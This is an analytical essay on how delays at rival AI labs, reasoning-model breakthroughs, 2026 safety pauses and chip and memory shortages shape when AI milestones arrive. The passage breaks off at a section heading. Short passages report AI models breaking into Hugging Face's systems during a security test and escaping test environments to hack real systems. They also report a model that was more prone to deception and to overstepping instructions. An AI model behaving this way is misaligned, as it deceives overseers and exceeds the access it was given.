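The release dates fit the reports. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had expected to see it. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus that year, but it never did, and its next Opus model came out in May 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis, however, wrote in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that the model had done well, and that Anthropic had not released it because it made more money by using the model to produce training data for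 a smaller one.

GPT-4.5 was also a real improvement over GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. OpenAI reported that it solved 36.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with the newer method, solved 87.3%.

### One recipe and one stock of text

People suspected two causes that all the labs had in common. One was the recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

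L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text are. With their estimate of 0.28 for β, each tenfold increase in training text cuts the last term roughly in half.

Every lab that used this recipe faced much the same curve of diminishing returns, even if it had better engineers or fewer broken chips, so the correlation ρ between their results was probably high. The formula also predicts only the error. Nobody had a good formula for how useful a model with a given error would be, so a lab could get exactly the error it expected and still be disappointed with the model.

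The other suspected cause was a shortage of good text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of extra compute is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so a hundred times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that labs would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and predicted that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

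A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. Using twenty times as much text would require 400 times as much compute. The compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace a 400-fold increase would take about four years, until 2028.

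So in 2024 labs were at most short of the best text, such as good explanations and working code, not of text in general. The Information reported that OpenAI had set up a team to deal with a shrinking supply of new high-quality text. Still, the evidence that a data shortage caused the slowdown is weaker than the evidence that the slowdown happened.

### Data limits since 2024

Labs have since found several ways to get more out of the same text. The simplest is to repeat it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition soon faded.

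Training a model on rewritten versions of a text works better than repeating the text. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI tested this in 2025 while developing its Kimi K2 model. A model trained once on each of ten versions rewritten by another model answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia-style text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead combined several models and changed how strongly training discourages memorising, which on a small scale achieved the same result with about a fifth of the text.

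Shumailov et al. (2024) showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on text written by earlier models forget rare facts and eventually produce nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this did not happen if the original human text stayed in the training set, where labs normally keep it.

More importantly, models began to learn from practice as well as text. They practice in training environments, which are software in which a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and receives an automatic score. The Chinese lab DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments for its V3.2 model. Labs can produce nearly unlimited practice where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Practice is harder to produce for work that only an expert can judge, so the data shortage has eased much more for some skills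 than for others.

Better pre-training also continues to improve models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pre-training with part of a jump as large as any the team had seen. The estimates by Villalobos and colleagues of when labs will run out of human text may still be right, but the timing of any slowdown in progress now depends less on that date.

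### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI published a way around the problem two months before newspapers reported it. On 12 September 2024, it released a preview of o1, the first widely available *reasoning model*, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. On the 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think, which gave labs two new uses for compute that didn't require more human text.

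| Lab | First public reasoning model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 with "Think" mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

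Some of these were early and fairly weak versions. The full DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, and solved 79.8% of the competition problems, about the same as the finished o1. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and explained its method in a paper. In one experiment from the paper, DeepSeek rewarded an ordinary pre-trained model mainly for correct final answers, and the model's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. After that, any lab with a good pre-trained model had a published method to follow.

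OpenAI had revealed much less, describing o1's training only in outline and hiding the model's full reasoning from users. In September, rivals mainly learned that the approach worked, and the example of the transistor suggests that this can be enough. OpenAI later told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in Nature in 2025 that it had not done so deliberately, although the web pages it trained on may have contained such output.

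Copying accounted for only part of the speed. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had been working on their own versions of the technique. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley had published a study of the benefits of longer thinking a month before o1 came out, and DeepSeek had described its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024. A rival would probably have released a reasoning model in 2025 even if OpenAI had not, but it is unknown how many months OpenAI saved the other labs.

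The episode supports the argument that having many labs offsets delays, because one lab's success with a different method ended the delay for all of them. While every lab depended on bigger pre-training runs, having more labs did little to shorten the delay. Then OpenAI got reasoning to work, and other labs copied it within months. OpenAI had already been working on reasoning for at least a year, so it did not need the slowdown as a prompt. Having many labs helps in this way only if someone is already trying another method, and if the obstacle blocks the current method rather than the goal itself.

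### OpenAI's postponements in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the labs' problem was that their models had dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model at that level can devise and carry out attacks on well-defended computer systems given only a goal. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A few weeks earlier, during a security test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

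OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the fullest account of the slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI now also had to secure the training environments that had helped labs get past the shortage of text, because a model that can run code during training can also attack the computers around it.

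OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the market by 11 September. It planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its instructions.

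OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after the planned release of its predecessor, GPT-6.1. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among public models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 would presumably have been weaker than GPT-6.2, so Anthropic's model fully offset the delay in the sense that it would have been the best public model in mid-November even if OpenAI had kept to its plan.

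Postponing a release, however, affects the race differently from postponing a training run. A lab can use an unreleased model for its own research, so the model may already be speeding up work on the next one while customers wait. The August measures probably slowed research more than the September decision did, because they stopped training and restricted what staff could do with Astra. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

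### Anthropic's later start

On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect it better against theft. He also wrote that no safety or security incident was behind the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

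Anthropic's six-week delay postponed the start of training, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats it as a delay to the release of a finished model. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (programs that detect attempts at misuse), and it limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls.

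Other measures may last longer. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

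Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it will matter much less for when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the later start delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the group's model, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run should begin in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

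The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but the comparison helps explain why announced delays are hard to add up. A two-week wait repeated for each model can delay later advances by a month, even though a single six-week delay can set them back by only days.

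### How widely labs held back

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be the only leading labs that published statements in this period about postponing training or releases for safety. Google DeepMind does not appear to have done anything comparable. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself. Calls for the industry to slow down are weaker evidence, since a company can sign one without slowing its own work.

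The two postponements were separate decisions with similar causes. Johnson writes that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from internal test environments, sometimes hacking into real systems. When models at several labs become dangerous at about the same time, the labs all need stronger safeguards then, so they share part of the delay even if no law or agreement requires it. A lab can still avoid that part by skipping the safeguards, at least until something goes wrong.

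Running safeguards also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. If compute were the only limit and a lab had to monitor everything, 12 months of work would take 14.4 months. The actual delay is smaller, because labs don't monitor all their work this way and compute isn't the only limit. But if every lab adopted similar monitoring, no lab could make up for the others' delay.

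### Delays that rivals can cover

Suppose that some labs hold back for a time d, and that this makes each of them finish later by the same amount. Let g be the gap between the leading lab and the first lab that does not hold back. If the leader is among those holding back, the earliest finish moves by whichever is smaller:

min(d, g)

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table assumes an American leader three months ahead of the next American lab and nine months ahead of the first Chinese one.

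| Who holds back | Delay to the first finish if they hold back for six weeks | If they hold back for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One lab that is not in the lead | None | None |
| The leading lab alone | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Every American lab | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| Every lab | 6 weeks | 12 months |

Rivals offset a long pause by the leader much better than a short one. If they are three months behind, they cannot offset a six-week pause at all, because the leader still finishes first.

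In practice, nobody knows in advance which lab will finish first. If one lab is delayed by d, the expected delay to the first finish is at most d times the chance that this lab would have been first. With five equally good labs, a six-week pause by one delays the first finish by at most 1.2 weeks on average. A pause by two delays it by at most 2.4 weeks, and a pause by all five delays it by the full six. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two top-ranked public models in November 2026, so their combined chance of finishing first is probably well above two in five. If it were 80%, a six-week pause by both would delay the first finish by up to 4.8 weeks on average.

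These figures are based on the assumption that the labs work independently. If the others rely on copying the leader, a pause by the leader slows them too and delays the first finish by more than the table shows. The same applies to Chinese labs that learn from American models.

Government action can delay a single lab or many at once. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and sought to approve access customer by customer. A request to one company leaves its rivals free to go ahead, but if the government made the same request of every American lab, none of them could offset the delay.

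Amodei has proposed a rule of the second kind, a federal law that would make labs wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be a bottleneck no matter how many labs were competing. Lifland's group estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small.

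The design of a law also affects how well competitors can make up for each other's delays. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to either limiting the compute that labs spend on AI research or blocking more capable models until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. It would stop the leading lab first while the others carried on to the same threshold. Once several labs were waiting there, the first to prove that its safeguards had caught up could continue, so competition would again shorten the delay, this time by speeding up safety work. A limit on research compute, which Lifland prefers, would slow every lab from the first day.

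### When only some labs pause

The usual objection to a voluntary pause is that it lets someone else take the lead. If the remaining labs are close behind, another company reaches the milestone at nearly the same date, perhaps one that cares less about safety. OpenAI makes a version of this argument. On the day of Amodei's essay, it published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A summary of the post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports OpenAI's view that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposes common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before going beyond an agreed level.

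Labs find it hard to agree on a pause. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but rivals might not agree. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI said it would build voluntary standards with other frontier labs, with or without government support, and push for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

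Amodei applies the same objection to whole countries. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American labs alone could slow down for 6 to 12 months before Chinese labs caught up. Lifland agrees that the lead is short, but he would pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing.

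People also disagree about whether one lab's caution makes others more cautious. Amodei argues that it does, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes recruits telling the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, after which those companies take more interest in that practice. If caution spreads this way, one lab's pause could delay them all. But Amodei concedes that a leading lab also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives this effect more weight, arguing that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November could have been a case of caution spreading, or equally two separate responses to the same summer of incidents.

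Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Such decisions also pose a problem for anyone forecasting from company statements, because a lab whose model is late for ordinary reasons would rather call the delay caution, and outsiders usually can't tell the difference. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic mislabeled a delay this way in 2026, and OpenAI described its August measures in unusual detail. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access to its models similar to what its own employees have, so they can better judge why a model is late.

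## Chips, memory and power: the shared supply of compute

A single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, so a failure there would delay every American lab at once, however many there are. This makes chips the most obvious bottleneck that competition cannot get around. So far, chip supply problems have caused less delay than one might expect. In 2024, the chip that most labs were waiting for arrived months late, but no frontier model is known to have been delayed as a result.

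### From chip design to electricity

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, describes the supply chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines for this step. Three other companies make *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that an AI chip needs, and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package. Server makers assemble the finished chips into racks, which data centres cool and supply with electricity.

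| Step | Main suppliers | Who depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Varies by lab, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon |
| Manufacture | TSMC | All leading American labs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | All leading American labs |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | All leading American labs |
| Servers | Several, including Dell | Varies by data centre |
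| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which hold about 71% of the world's AI compute | OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost everything they use |
| Electricity | Local grids and on-site power plants | Each site separately |

Google has its own chips, called TPUs, so a design mistake at Nvidia does not affect them. But TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and both need the same memory. Labs' delays are therefore less correlated when the problem is in chip design than when it is in manufacturing or memory. They are probably least correlated when the problem is electricity, since a data centre that waits an extra year for its grid connection delays only the labs that were going to use it.

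Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are scarcer for AI chipmakers than advanced silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced silicon. Most of that silicon went into phones, computers and other products. AI companies can get more silicon by outbidding phone makers, but to get more memory they have to wait for new production lines.

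### Nvidia's Blackwell delay

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which most labs were using in 2024. According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2024 that Blackwell would start shipping in the company's second quarter, which ended in July. Nvidia shipped only samples that quarter. On 3 August, Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed a report by The Information that large shipments would not come until early 2025.

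A GB200, the version most big customers had ordered, links two Blackwell processors. DatacenterDynamics reported that TSMC found a fault in the part connecting them. TechPowerUp explains that the package warped because its materials expanded by different amounts as they warmed up. Some finished chips worked, but too many were defective. Nvidia changed the mask, the stencil for printing the circuits, and mass production of the corrected chips reportedly began in late October. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* quotes Huang accepting full blame on Nvidia's behalf.

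Nvidia never described this as much of a delay. Fortune (2024) noted that fourth-quarter shipping was still within the company's announced range, though at the late end.

The customers were the largest in the industry. Google had ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips for well over $10 billion, and Meta had placed a $10 billion order. Microsoft had expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 chips ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. Getting a large cluster running usually takes another three months after the chips arrive, so that date was no longer realistic.

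Nvidia's GB200 racks then overheated. Nvidia asked its suppliers to change the design several times, according to Liu and Gardizy's *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers*. Huang denied any overheating problem, but TechSpot reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut their orders for the racks. OpenAI asked Microsoft for Hopper chips instead.

Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that, as of August 2025, nobody had completed a large training run on the new GB200 racks. Labs were still training frontier models on Hopper chips and Google's TPUs. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mixture of Hopper and GB200 systems, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on GB200s. These releases came about a year after Microsoft had expected to have the chips ready. Only part of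 that year was delay. Training and testing a model takes months anyway, and Patel and Nishball thought the new racks were only slightly slower to become useful than earlier generations.

Blackwell's delay does not explain the late arrival of GPT-4.5, because Microsoft expected that model in mid-2024, before anyone was due to have a large Blackwell cluster. The delay may well have made some later model smaller or later than its developers wanted, but no lab has said so. Labs could keep using older chips and buying more of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so any shortfall was temporary.

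### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. These problems were reportedly the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May.

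American labs and DeepSeek's Chinese rivals that trained on other chips were unaffected. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July, so having several labs made up for DeepSeek's delay for anyone waiting for the next strong Chinese model.

The underlying cause was less specific to DeepSeek. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. The controls also restrict what every Chinese lab can buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip from 2022, by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million H100 equivalents. That is a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide and not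 much more than OpenAI had by itself.

### Supply in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled faster, every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites used by several different labs among the record holders.

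Demand for compute has grown even faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough compute. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May.

Packaging was the scarcest part of the chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and by the second half of 2025 memory had become the scarcest part. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that TSMC's packaging shortfall will narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026, but the wait for chips has not shortened, because there is too little memory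 to put in the packages. The most advanced silicon may become the next shortage, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need a manufacturing process that other buyers also want.

A lab cannot avoid a memory shortage by switching to another designer's chips. Google's latest TPU also needs more memory than earlier ones, so Google and Nvidia are competing for the output of the same three memory makers.

Chips are useless without electricity, and AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. But electricity differs from chips and memory in that companies can look for a better site or build their own supply. Fortune reported in March that Meta had ordered ten gas-fired power plants for one campus in Louisiana, more than triple its original plan. Anthropic instead rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival SpaceX.

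Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that money does not seem to be the immediate limit. It could become one, because the five largest cloud companies' spending on equipment was on course to exceed, by the third quarter of 2026, what their businesses brought in. If investors lost confidence in AI, every lab that depends on borrowed money or rented chips would be affected at about the same time.

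### How the labs divide it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
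| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

These shares are fairly even, but they are a year old, and Anthropic in particular has grown quickly since. Its spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

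The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other uses. For now, a leading lab can expand by taking compute from companies that aren't in the race. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total. If their compute keeps quadrupling every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Well before then, each will find it hard to grow faster than chip production except by taking compute from the other.

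### Why small training runs still need a lot of compute

The strongest evidence that compute matters less than people think comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of, took about 5 × 10²⁶. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter there points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's very best ones could have used more.

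Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the small training runs to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's data also show models improving with hardly any change in pre-training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

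Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rough calculation shows why he can believe both. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves around 40% of that. With the 1.19 million H100 equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than two and a half days. Ten such runs would use less than a month of a year's compute. So nearly all of Anthropic's compute must go to something other than the final training of its models.

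Labs use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Labs run these experiments to find better algorithms. Researchers may have a hundred ideas for improving a model, and they have to train many small models to learn which few work. Developing a model can therefore take a great deal of compute even if training the final version takes little.

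Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If AI tools made the researchers four times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. It would be four times as fast only if the lab also had four times as much compute for experiments. The exact exponents are uncertain, but some dependence on both inputs is hard to avoid, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

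The formula matters for a current dispute over how much of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research came from AI. By Tadepalli's account, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's speedup to AI. He argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

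Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because some improvements greatly help large models but barely help small ones, so a lab benefits from them only after its training runs have grown. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this ties software progress to hardware, but guesses that the effect is small given how companies measure their progress.

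If compute for research is as important as Kaplan believes, taking it away should slow a lab considerably. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of labs' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. This forecast comes from a model, but the delay is far longer than the few days by which the same group expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run to delay dangerous capabilities.

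### One lab with all the compute

One lab with all the compute that five labs now share could reach a milestone sooner than the first of the five. In the earlier example, five equal labs each need 36 months on average. If all of that time is research whose speed follows Tadepalli's formula, a lab with the same researchers but five times the compute would work 5^0.45, or about 2.1, times as fast and finish at about month 17. The first of five independent labs finishes at month 25.5, or at month 28.6 if half of the variation in their finishing times is shared.

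On these assumptions, the single lab does much better than five independent labs. It loses that advantage only if the exponent on compute is below about 0.21, less than half of Tadepalli's figure.

The earlier formula for split resources gives the opposite answer, with five labs about 1.6 times as fast as one. The answers differ because the earlier formula treats the milestone as a lucky find that any lab might make in any month, while Tadepalli's formula describes steady work in which each improvement builds on the last, and five labs that keep their results to themselves each do much of the same work.

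Real research has some of both. If the way to a milestone is already clear, splitting the compute probably costs time. If nobody knows which method will work, a single lab might put everything into the wrong one, as OpenAI might have done if it had spent all its compute on bigger pre-training runs instead of reasoning models. A single lab's researchers might also run out of good ideas to test before they had used five times the compute. With only one lab, there would also be less compute in total, because competition between labs is part of why companies are building so many data centres.

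Labs have found ways to reduce the waste from splitting compute among them. They avoid repeating some work by copying each other's results, and compute can move to whoever values it most. For example, Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second SpaceX site.

### When chips come late, or early

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from a shock that hits every lab. Suppose that each lab's compute quadruples every year, and that a disruption at TSMC delays all of this growth by three months. Each lab then has 29% less compute at any given date than it had planned. Research runs 14% slower, so work that would have taken 12 months takes 14, whether there are five labs or fifty.

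This is probably worse than the Blackwell delay, which held up one company's new chips while its older ones kept shipping. A long interruption at TSMC would be even worse, because there would be no older chips to buy instead.

The same calculation applies when supply is better than expected. If chips arrive three months ahead of plan, every lab has 41% more compute than it expected, and 12 months of work takes a little over 10. Something like this happened in 2023, when Nvidia's sales of AI chips more than quadrupled after the release of ChatGPT. A forecast that includes a margin for supply problems should also allow for better supply. For example, the memory shortage could end before 2028, and every lab that buys from the same three companies would benefit at once.

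## How far apart rival AI labs finish

The gaps between rival labs' finishing times are a better guide to the correlation ρ than the fact that the labs share suppliers, methods and setbacks, which doesn't give a value on its own. Recent evidence puts the third of five leading labs very roughly three months behind the first in reaching a given level of ability. This suggests competition brings the first finish forward by about three months, or more if the labs are close together because they copy each other.

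### What a gap measures

In the model with shared and own delays, the shared part cancels out of the gaps between labs. The middle one of five draws is zero on average and the lowest is −1.163, which gives

expected gap between the first and middle lab = 1.163σ√(1 − ρ)

On average, a single lab finishes at μ and the first of five finishes earlier by the average gap, so that gap equals the time saved by having five labs. Anyone who watched enough races could measure the saving without knowing σ, ρ or how late the labs were running. In the five-lab example, the gap averages 10.5 months if the labs are independent, 4.7 months at ρ = 0.8 and 2.3 months at ρ = 0.95.

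Outsiders sometimes know only the first two finish dates, but they can still estimate the saving from the gap between them. The second-lowest of five draws averages −0.495, so with five labs the saving is about 1.74 times the gap. With only two labs, the saving is half the gap.

One race is weak evidence because the gap varies widely by chance. With five independent labs, the 10.5-month gap has a standard deviation of 6 months, so a gap of only three or four months would sometimes occur.

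### Copying or a common cause

Copying can narrow the gap between labs' finish times without reducing the time that competition saves. If the leader finishes at month 25.5 and every other lab can rebuild the result in two months, outsiders see a gap of two months, although competition has saved 10.5 months. If labs also copy unfinished work, as in the earlier two-step example, competition saves even more time.

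The best evidence against copying is secrecy. If two labs hid their work until both had finished, and no staff moved between them, they probably finished close together because of something they had in common. Using different methods is also evidence against copying, since a lab that copied would probably have used the leader's method.

Finish dates can give a false impression of how far apart labs are. Labs that take the same exam all finish on the same day, and a company can rush out an announcement because a rival is about to make one. It therefore helps to know when each lab started and what it had heard about its rivals' work by then.

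### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

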